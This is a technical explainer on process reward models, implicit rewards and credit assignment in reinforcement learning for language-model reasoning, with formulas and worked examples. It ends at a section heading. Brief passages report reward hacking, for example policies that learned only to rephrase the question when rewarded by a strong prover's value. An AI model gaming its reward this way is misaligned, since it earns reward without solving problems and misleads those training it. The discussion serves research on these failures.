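# Process reward models and implicit rewards for language model reasoning: how critic design affects credit assignment

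## One reward for a long chain of reasoning

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores the individual steps of a written solution, such as the lines of a mathematical derivation. Developers use PRMs when they train language models by reinforcement learning on problems that take many steps to solve. In this training, the language model writes solutions, each solution receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make solutions with high rewards more probable. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with a known result or runs the code against unit tests. The verifier returns a single reward for the whole solution, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is incorrect, however long the solution is.

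A single reward for a whole solution does not separate the steps that helped from those that hurt. A solution that goes wrong in its ninth line may have eight good lines, and a derivation with an error sometimes still reaches the correct answer. Credit assignment is the problem of dividing responsibility for the result among the steps. A process reward model (PRM) is one tool for this. It belongs to a wider class called critics, which are learned models whose scores for partial or complete solutions are used in training. Some critics learn from labels on individual steps. Others learn only from final answers, and their step scores, called implicit rewards, are computed by comparing probabilities from two language models.

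The language model being trained is called the policy. It writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A step is a block of consecutive tokens, usually a line or a paragraph. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment for language models, a typical solution takes about 500 tokens for grade-school word problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. In the simplest form of training, all the tokens in a solution share one reward.

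### From a reward to a change in probabilities

At position $t$ the policy has a prefix $s_t$, meaning the problem plus everything written so far, and it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$ to every possible next token $a$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Training samples a complete solution, obtains its reward, and then raises or lowers the log-probability of each token that the policy chose. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, write the average direction of this change, the policy gradient, as

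$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make a token more probable. The advantage $A$ is a plain number that sets the size and sign of the move.

Three further quantities define the advantage. The return $G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$ is the total reward from token $t$ to the end. With a verifier as the only source of reward, every $r$ is zero except the last, so all tokens of a solution have the same return $R$. The value function $V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t]$ is the return to expect if the policy carries on from this prefix. For rewards of 0 and 1 it has a simple reading: $V(s_t)$ is the chance that the policy, continuing from here, reaches the correct answer. The action value $Q(s_t,a_t)$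 is the same expectation once the policy has also chosen token $a_t$. The advantage is the difference:

$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The second form holds because adding a particular token to a text always produces the same new text. An action's advantage is how much it changes the chance of success.

Nobody knows $V$ exactly, so every practical method estimates the advantage. The oldest, REINFORCE, simply puts the return in its place. With rewards of 0 and 1 it then pushes up every token of every correct solution and ignores the incorrect ones, which is right on average and very noisy. Subtracting a baseline $b$, so that each token's weight is $G_t - b$, reduces the noise. It introduces no bias as long as $b$ does not depend on the token under judgement, and the proof, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*,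 set out, takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one. A push of equal strength on all of them therefore cancels out.

### Group baselines and value models

Where does the baseline come from? The cheapest answer is to sample several solutions to the same problem and compare them with one another. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to language models, draws $G$ solutions and gives solution $i$ the advantage

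$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

The baseline for each solution excludes that solution's own reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this makes the baseline independent of the solution being evaluated, so the gradient estimate is unbiased.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation:

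$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Including a solution's own reward in the mean multiplies the difference between that reward and the mean by $(G-1)/G$, which is 7/8 for a group of eight. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the resulting bias negligible in *The Optimal Token Baseline*. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect because it rescales each problem's update separately. Both methods give every token in a solution the same advantage.

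Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead uses a second network, the value model, which predicts $V(s_t)$ at every token. PPO trains it alongside the policy to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the returns that follow. PPO then uses these predictions to compute a separate advantage for each token, usually through generalized advantage estimation, a weighted blend of short-range and long-range estimates. It also clips the update, so that once a token's probability has moved a set distance from its value under the policy that generated the solution, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. GRPO kept the clipping and dropped the value model. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the method of estimating the advantage and the loss that uses it can be chosen separately.

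The value model adds to PPO's memory use. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once: the policy, a fixed reference copy, the value model and a reward model. *DeepSeekMath* adds that a reward given only at the last token makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token.

### A solution with one bad step

Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, and one of its failed solutions has four steps. We can estimate the chance of success after each step by having the policy finish the solution many times from that point and counting the share of correct answers. Say the chance is 0.5 at the start and 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.0 after the four steps. Step 3 is the mistake, perhaps a lost minus sign. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated chances of success this way on MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that most steps changed them little or not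 at all.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success before the step | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Chance of success after the step | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Change (the step's advantage) | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Credit under RLOO | −0.57 | −0.57 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| Credit under GRPO | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The last two rows assume a group of eight solutions, four of them correct. For RLOO, the other seven solutions include four correct ones, so the baseline is 4/7 and the advantage is 0 − 4/7 = −0.57. For GRPO the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, which gives −1. (That is the population formula, as Wang and colleagues state it; software that divides by $G-1$ inside the standard deviation gives −0.94.)

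The changes in the third row add up to 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, the outcome minus the starting value. This holds for any numbers, because each intermediate chance is added once and subtracted once, and so cancels. The true step advantages therefore divide among the steps the same total surprise that a single outcome reward measures, and put most of it where the solution went wrong.

### The cost of uniform credit, and why it works anyway

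In this solution, uniform credit penalizes the two correct steps as much as the mistake. It can also reward the mistake. After the faulty third step, one continuation in ten still reaches the correct answer, and when the policy samples such a continuation, GRPO raises the probability of every token in the solution, including those in the step that lost the minus sign. If all solutions in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, even if one solution went wrong in its first line and another in its last. When the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, about two in three groups of eight contain only failures.

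Even so, uniform credit is correct on average, as the example shows. Suppose the baseline is 0.5, the policy's true success rate. Every token of a correct solution then gets +0.5, and every token of an incorrect one gets −0.5. Among solutions that begin with the same two steps, those that go on to make the mistake succeed 10% of the time, so the mistake's average credit is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.4. Averaged over all the third steps the policy might write, the success rate is 70% and the credit is +0.2. Credit shared by all the possible third steps cancels in the average update, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change that update. This leaves the mistake with −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, which is its advantage in the table.

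This averaging takes many samples. Step 1 has a true advantage of +0.1, but in any one solution it receives +0.5 or −0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. It takes about 24 solutions that begin with this step to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.1, the size of the effect itself, and about 96 to reduce it to 0.05. A policy seldom writes the same long prefix twice, so most of the averaging has to happen across similar tokens in different solutions and problems. How well that works is an empirical question.

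Ahmadian and colleagues argued that uniform credit is good enough. Because the reward belongs to the complete answer, they treated the answer as a single action and did not model partial answers. They argued that a trained language model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each position, so its gradients are much less noisy than those of the randomly initialised networks that had prompted earlier concerns. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on dialogue, they varied how much PPO relied on its value model's predictions for later text, and obtained the highest reward with no such reliance. However, the tasks were dialogue and summarisation, with a learned reward for the whole response, so the result provides little evidence about derivations with one decisive error.

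Giving every token the same advantage can work even for long chains of reasoning. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter solutions. Yet DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO and rule-based rewards for reasoning, averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Wang and colleagues report that the developers of Qwen 3 also used GRPO with a verifier's outcome reward, and that the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1 in 170 training steps. Neither run compared this approach with a good critic under equal conditions, so they don't show how inefficient it is. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it looks good partly because PPO's value models, the usual alternative, are poor. In their tests, these models were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps, so a method loses very little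 by dropping them.

### Why longer solutions are noisier

With an outcome reward, the gradient estimate from one solution is the reward minus the baseline, multiplied by a sum with one term per token. Li and colleagues describe two sources of noise in this product. The sum behaves like a random walk, so its variance grows with the number of terms. The same uncertain outcome also multiplies every term, including those for the many tokens that did not affect it.

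In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) estimate that a solution of length $L$ has gradient variance $V_0 L$, if each token contributes about the same variance $V_0$ and the contributions are roughly uncorrelated. To check this, they sampled 128 solutions to one mathematics problem from Qwen2.5-7B and measured how far each solution's gradient lay from the average. The squared distance rose in proportion to length. The test is narrow because it covers one problem and the attention weights of one layer, though an appendix gives further examples. If the rule holds, a solution of 20,000 tokens has forty times the variance of one with 500, or about six times the typical error.

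This noise can end a training run. Li and colleagues describe models that improve for hundreds of steps until the gradient suddenly surges and accuracy collapses. Some remedies don't need a critic. GRPO divides each solution's contribution by its length, which damps the noise, but He and colleagues show that the updates then shrink as solutions grow longer during training. Li and colleagues instead compute a different baseline for each token position, weighting the group's rewards by how uncertain the policy has been up to that point. With four solutions per problem, they matched the performance of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens. A critic has to improve on these corrections, which take little compute. But the corrections can't distinguish a sound step from a faulty one, since the weights in the second method depend only on the policy's confidence.

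### Two places for a critic in the update

A critic can supply that missing information by adding a reward for each step. A token's return is then the sum of all rewards from its position onward. In one variant in *DeepSeekMath*, a PRM scores each step, the algorithm normalises the scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the last. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that a step's reward should measure progress, meaning how much the step changes the chance of a correct answer. In the example, these changes are +0.1, +0.1, −0.6 and −0.1, although the paper measures progress with a different policy from the one in training. An added reward generally changes what training maximises. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the critic overrates some habit of writing and the policy earns more reward by acquiring it, whether or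 not it solves more problems.

A critic can also serve as a baseline. It estimates the value of the prefix, and training subtracts that estimate but still optimizes only the verifier's reward. The simplest version gives each step the outcome minus the estimated value at the step's start. With perfect estimates, the four steps of the example get −0.5, −0.6, −0.7 and −0.1. Errors in the critic cannot bias this version, because the estimate is fixed before the policy writes the step, but in a single failed solution the sound steps are still penalized nearly as much as the mistake. Subtracting the value before each step from the value after it isolates the mistake better, giving +0.1, +0.1, −0.6 and −0.1, but errors in the critic can bias these credits. If the critic misses the lost minus sign and still puts the chance of success at 0.7 after step 3, the mistake gets a credit of 0, and step 4,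 which only carried it forward, gets −0.7.

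## Training a process reward model on step labels

An explicit PRM learns from solutions with labeled steps, and what its scores mean depends on what the labels measure. A correctness label records whether the step itself is sound. A value label gives the chance of success after the step, and a progress label gives the change in that chance.

The failed solution from the running example, in which step 3 loses a minus sign, shows how much these meanings differ. The last column of the table covers a wrong but harmless step instead, where the policy miscalculates a perimeter in a problem that asks only for an area. No later step depends on the perimeter, so the chance of success stays at 0.7.

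| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Harmless slip in place of step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | correct | correct | wrong | unclear | wrong |
| Value | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Progress | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0 |

The slip and the lost minus sign get the same correctness label. The slip gets a higher value label than the sound first step, because value labels mostly reflect how promising the solution already was. Progress labels penalize the lost minus sign but not the slip. Step 4 has no clear correctness label, because it follows correctly from a false line. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore ask only whether a prefix contains an error anywhere.

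Researchers disagree about what a PRM should measure. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, hold that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, and that a value model should predict future success. *Rewarding Progress* takes the opposite view, arguing that rewarding correctness may not improve a policy the most because the policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer.

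### Labels from people

Step labels first came from human annotators. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using the grade-school word problems of the GSM8K dataset. They counted both wrong final answers and trace errors, where the final answer is right but at least one step is wrong. Reward models trained on the two kinds of feedback performed about equally well. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest in *Math-Shepherd* (2023) that this is because GSM8K solutions are short.

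In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI turned to the harder MATH problems and concluded that process supervision produces much more reliable reward models than outcome supervision. They also released PRM800K, a dataset of human labels rating the steps of GPT-4's solutions as good, neutral or bad. Active learning reduced the cost by selecting the solutions most worth labelling. Papers in 2026 still used PRM800K as the human-labelled reference, but few groups have repeated the labelling effort. Labellers must be able to follow the mathematics, and Luo and colleagues, in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), call human labelling difficult to scale.

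Another argument for process supervision was safety. It rewards reasoning that people have read and endorse, whereas an outcome reward accepts any reasoning that ends in the right answer. Uesato and colleagues were particularly interested, for safety reasons, in the errors that checking the final answer misses. The argument is weaker when the step labels come from final answers, because nobody has endorsed the steps.

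### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang and colleagues replaced the labellers with a second language model, the completer. It takes a solution up to step $i$ and writes $N$ different endings, and a program compares their final answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ with the known answer $a^*$. The label for the step is then either hard or soft:

$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

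The PRM reads the solution and outputs a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1 after each step. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between scores and labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big]$$

Sampling the continuations takes nearly all the compute. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, labelling one solution takes 80 samples. Continuations from later steps are shorter, so the total text is equivalent to about 36 complete solutions. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions with eight continuations per step. They describe the computing cost as a limitation, but say it is still significantly lower than the cost of human annotation.

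Hard labels overestimate a prefix. If the completer succeeds from it with probability $p$, the chance of a positive label from $N$ continuations is $1-(1-p)^N$. After the lost minus sign, $p$ is 0.1, so the chance that the mistake gets a positive label rises from 34% with four continuations to 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels agreed with the manual ones 86% of the time at $N=4$, and less often as $N$ grew.

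Soft labels are unbiased estimates of a prefix's value, but as correctness labels they are too low for sound prefixes. Step 1 of the example gets about 0.6 although it is correct. Soft labels are also noisy, since with eight continuations the standard error at $p=0.6$ is 0.17, which is more than the difference between steps 1 and 2. Even hard labels can be too low on difficult problems. If a correct prefix seldom leads to success, all eight continuations may fail, and the step is then labeled 0.

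Despite this noise, PPO with step scores from the *Math-Shepherd* PRM raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for PPO with a learned outcome reward. But using the same PRM to choose among 256 solutions from the improved policy gave 41.1% accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH, below the 42.3% from majority voting. Wang and colleagues suspect that the PRM was no longer strong enough to supervise the better policy.

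### Verdicts from a language model

A language model can also judge the steps directly. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), a program splits the solution into steps and merges any step shorter than 12 tokens with a neighbour. The judge then examines each step alongside the problem and the steps before and after it. Unlike sampling, this method doesn't need a known answer.

Such a judge can serve as a generative PRM, with its verdicts as step scores, or it can label data for a smaller model. *SCAN* (2025) describes the latter as distilling a large model's ability to find errors. The smaller model can lose much of that ability. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, Zhang and colleagues report an F1 score of 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as a judge and 46.5 for a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on its verdicts. F1 here is the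 harmonic mean of the accuracies on faulty and faultless solutions. A stronger reasoning model from 2024, o1-mini, scored 87.9. However, a generative judge has to write text for every solution it scores, while a small PRM scores all the steps in a single pass.

Proof steps are harder to label because a proof has no final answer to compare a continuation with. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step labels for written proofs on Lean, a formal language in which a program can check each inference.

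### What the Qwen comparison found

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model separately on labels from each source. They tested the resulting models on ProcessBench and by best-of-8 selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of eight solutions.

| Source of the labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
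|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Sampled continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the fewest samples, even though they cover only MATH problems and two of the four parts of ProcessBench are harder. In best-of-8 selection, the Qwen team's sampled labels scored highest of the four, but a majority vote scored higher still, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to policies often reaching right answers through flawed steps. Best-of-8 counts only the final answer, so a critic that detects those flaws can score lower as a result.

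ProcessBench in turn favours PRMs trained on labels that measure correctness, so part of the gap comes from the benchmark's design. A model that has learned to estimate value will give low scores to correct work on a hard problem, and the results fit this. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the benchmark, the PRM trained on Qwen's sampled labels wrongly flagged errors in 46% of the error-free solutions, compared with 5% for the PRM trained on the judge's verdicts.

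The two automatic sources of labels work better together. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which sampling and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and training on it matched the ProcessBench score from training on the judge's full set. In a larger run of 3 million samples, hard and soft labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better after it.

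Zhang and colleagues got the best results with the most lenient rule, which counts a step as correct if any of its eight continuations succeeds. Results got worse as they raised the threshold. This seems at odds with the arithmetic above, but it is probably because a stricter rule accepts fewer wrong steps but also rejects more correct ones on hard problems. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, which combined the lenient rule with the judge's filter, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the model trained on PRM800K, though it also had much more training data. Good step labels therefore no longer require human marking, at least for mathematics with known answers.

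### Rewarding progress under a second policy

A progress label depends on whose chance of success it measures. The policy in training is the obvious choice, but an outcome reward already credits that policy's progress on average, so a bonus for it would only make the update larger. *Rewarding Progress* therefore uses a different policy, called the prover and written $\mu$. The weight on step $a_h$ after prefix $s_h$ becomes

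$$Q^{\pi}(s_h,a_h) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the action value for the policy in training, $A^\mu$ is the step's advantage for the prover, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. A critic called a process advantage verifier learns to predict $A^\mu$ from continuations that the prover writes.

The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak. One that solves the problem from every prefix gives every step a progress of zero, and so does one that always fails. A convenient family of provers lets the policy try $K$ times and keeps the best attempt. If the selection is perfect, such a prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q^\pi)^K$. Applied to the running example, this gives:

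| Prover | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself ($K=1$) | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| Best of 4 | +0.04 | +0.02 | −0.65 | −0.34 |
| Best of 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.97 |

With 32 attempts, the prover nearly always recovers from the lost minus sign, so the mistake has almost no effect on its success rate and step 4 gets the blame instead. A moderate prover helps most when the policy is weak. If a good step raises the policy's chance of success from 0.02 to 0.05, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds rises from 0.08 to 0.19, a gain more than three times as large. The theoretical analysis in *Rewarding Progress* adds that the prover's ranking of steps must not conflict too much with the policy's. Within these limits, a prover can be weaker than the policy and still improve it.

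Value under a strong prover is an even worse reward. Such a prover's chance of success stays near 1 after a step that only restates the question, so that step gets almost the maximum reward. In the experiments, policies trained on this reward ended up only rephrasing the question.

*Rewarding Progress* also applied the combined score to beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the best few. The paper illustrates the benefit with an example in which a step from one prefix lowers its value from 0.60 to 0.55, while a step from another raises its value from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by value alone would put the harmful step first because 0.55 is higher than 0.50.

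The experiments used Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. Beam search with a best-of-4 prover was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. The reported saving in compute is 1.5 to 5 times in the abstract, but 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest in the results section. Provers with 4 attempts did better than those with 2 or 32. For the 27-billion-parameter policy, the 9-billion model was a better prover than the 27-billion model itself.

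In reinforcement learning, the progress bonus gave the 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies over 7% higher accuracy than outcome rewards alone (over 6% in the preprint's abstract). They also reached a given accuracy in about a sixth of the training. The best prover for both was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. The policies soon surpassed it, but the fixed critic kept helping. The gain is large compared with the 1–2% improvement over outcome rewards from earlier PRMs with automatic labels, but the evidence comes from small models and one family of problems. The sixfold saving applies only to the policy's training and excludes the compute needed to sample continuations for the critic's labels. *Rewarding Progress* found it better to sample many solutions with few continuations each when the labelling budget was small, and more continuations per prefix when it was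 larger.

### Explicit PRMs without step labels

The easiest way to label steps is to use the solution's final result. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) marks every step correct if the final answer is right and every step wrong if it is not. Like uniform credit, this treats all steps in a solution the same. However, the steps that follow any prefix of a solution are one sampled continuation of it, so these are sampled labels with $N=1$, and a large enough dataset averages out some of their noise.

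To absorb more of it, FreePRM gives each step three probabilities that add up to one: right ($p^r$), wrong ($p^w$) and a buffer ($p^b$) for cases that the final answer cannot settle. With $\hat y$ as the solution's label and $T$ as the number of steps, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\big[\hat y\,\log(p_t^r+\beta_t p_t^b) + (1-\hat y)\log(p_t^w+\beta_t p_t^b)\big]$$

The switch $\beta_t$ is 1 with probability $p_t^b$ and 0 otherwise. When it is 1, the buffer counts towards whichever label the step has, so an uncertain step adds little to the loss. If it were always 1, the model could keep the loss low by assigning all its probability to the buffer. The last step gets no buffer and a larger weight $w_T$ because it is most closely tied to the final answer.

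Trained on the *Math-Shepherd* solutions, FreePRM scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 for a PRM trained on the same dataset's sampled step labels. Ablations on a fifth of the data raise some doubt about the explanation. The random buffer added 6 points and giving the last step more weight added another 15, so most of the gain came from stronger supervision by the final answer. The score also varied erratically with the amount of data, from 49.1 with a fifth of the solutions to 41.7 with two fifths and 53.0 with all of them, so differences of a few points between such models may mean little.

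Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, dispense with final answers as well. They insert a plus sign after each step that they suppose to be correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, and then read off the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to these signs. The score for a first error at step $j$ is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+}$$

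One method places several solutions in one text and scores them jointly, so that earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. The PRM is then trained with reinforcement learning to propose error positions with high joint scores. Training took 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised PRM on the same data.

The resulting unsupervised PRM averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, while the underlying 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged about 37 when it scored each solution separately by the same formula. That baseline is weak, though, because Sun and colleagues list 52.2 for the same model when it gives explicit verdicts and takes a majority vote. The PRM thus uses the model's judgement with less computation, but there is no sign that it judges better. In best-of-8 selection, the PRM reached 60.1% and nine PRMs trained with labels all fell between 60.0%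 and 60.8%, so that test hardly separates critics.

When it was used as the training reward, with the minimum rule for turning step scores into credit and no verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model scored about 4 points higher, averaged over three benchmarks, than when trained on the verifier's reward. Gadetsky and colleagues saw no reward hacking in their runs on mathematics models, but it did occur with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

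Jia and colleagues go back to final answers but assume that a solution fails if, and only if, at least one of its steps is wrong. Their PRM predicts for each prefix the probability $p_t$ that it contains an error. A pooling formula combines these into one prediction for the whole solution, which training compares with the final-answer label:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

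Here $\alpha$ is a temperature, unrelated to the bonus weight above. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, $\hat p$ approaches the largest $p_t$, the weakest link, and as $\alpha$ grows very large, $\hat p$ approaches the average. Using the maximum itself failed in practice, although it fits the assumption best. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the model could predict the outcome from that prefix alone and stopped giving meaningful scores to the earlier ones. The softer weights ensure that every prefix has some influence.

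That influence can lead training to raise the error scores of sound steps. In the running example, the ideal predictions are 0, 0, 1 and 1. With $\alpha=1$ they pool to only 0.73, although the solution is certainly wrong, so training still pushes up the scores of the first two steps, which are sound. With $\alpha=0.2$ they pool to 0.99. The proof that training recovers the true labels requires a sufficiently small $\alpha$, but Jia and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ in the main experiments, a value they selected on the MATH part of ProcessBench.

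Using the *Math-Shepherd* solutions and their final-answer labels, the method scored 37.6 on ProcessBench with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 30.9 for the next best method, an implicit PRM. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, it scored 40.2 against 38.1. The comparison leaves out FreePRM, which reported a score of 53.0 using the same starting model and solutions. Ranking the two would require a shared test under equal conditions.

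In a separate experiment, Jia and colleagues derived the label for each solution from the human step labels in PRM800K. A solution counted as wrong if annotators had found an error in it, even if its final answer was right. With $\alpha=0.2$, pooling performed almost as well as a PRM trained on all the individual step labels. Labels based on final answers are less reliable, because a solution with a harmless slip can still reach the right answer, and training then treats all its steps as correct.

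## Deriving step rewards from a model trained on final answers

An implicit PRM is an ordinary language model trained on solutions marked right or wrong. Its score for a step depends on how much more probable the step is under this model than under a fixed reference model, so it needs no separate output for step scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* as a way to get step scores using the same labels as an outcome reward model, which needs only one per solution.

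### From a solution's score to its steps

Let $\pi_\phi$ be the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model (usually the checkpoint from which training started) and $y$ a complete solution to problem $x$. The solution's score is

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. A score above zero means that training has made the solution more probable. A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a solution is a sum over its tokens, and the score splits in the same way. The terms up to token $t$ add up to the prefix score:

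$$q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

A step's score is the prefix score at its end minus the prefix score at its start. One pass through each model gives the scores for all the steps.

Training uses only the complete solution. With a label $l$ of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,l\,\log \sigma(r(y)) + (1-l)\log(1-\sigma(r(y)))\,\big]$$

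where the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Minimizing the loss makes right solutions more probable than they were under the reference model and wrong ones less probable. No term in it refers to a single step.

### The prefix score as an average over completions

Yuan and colleagues' central result links the score of a prefix to the scores of all the complete solutions that could follow from it:

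$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

The expectation covers every way in which the reference model might finish the prefix, weighted by how likely it is to do so.

The proof is short. By the definition of the score, $e^{r(y)/\beta} = \pi_\phi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Write $p$ for the prefix and $\pi(p)$ for the total probability of all solutions that begin with it. The reference model finishes $p$ as $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(p)$, so the expectation is

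$$\sum_{y \text{ starting with } p} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{\sum_{y} \pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p)} = \frac{\pi_\phi(p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p)}$$

Multiplying the logarithm of the last ratio by $\beta$ gives $q_t$.

For example, suppose every solution has two steps. The first is either A or B, and the second leads to a right or a wrong answer.

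| | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the trained model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then right | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.60 |
| A, then wrong | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| B, then right | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.60 |
| B, then wrong | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Prefix A | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| Prefix B | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The reference model succeeds 80% of the time after A, so the weighted average of the ratios is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.36, which matches the ratio for the prefix. After B it succeeds 20% of the time, and the average is 0.64. With $\beta = 1$, A scores 0.31 as the first step and B scores −0.45. Although nobody labelled either step, A scores higher because more of the completions that follow it are right.

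The rewards for the second steps also make sense. A step that reaches the right answer gets a reward of 0.16 after A and 0.92 after B, where success was less likely. A step that reaches a wrong answer gets −1.22 after A and −0.47 after B.

Yuan and colleagues call $q_t$ an exact expectation of the outcome reward, which is slightly too strong. Averaging exponentials and then taking the logarithm gives extra weight to the highest-scoring completions. For prefix B, the two solution scores have a plain average of −0.64, but the prefix score is −0.45.

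### The earlier result for preference training

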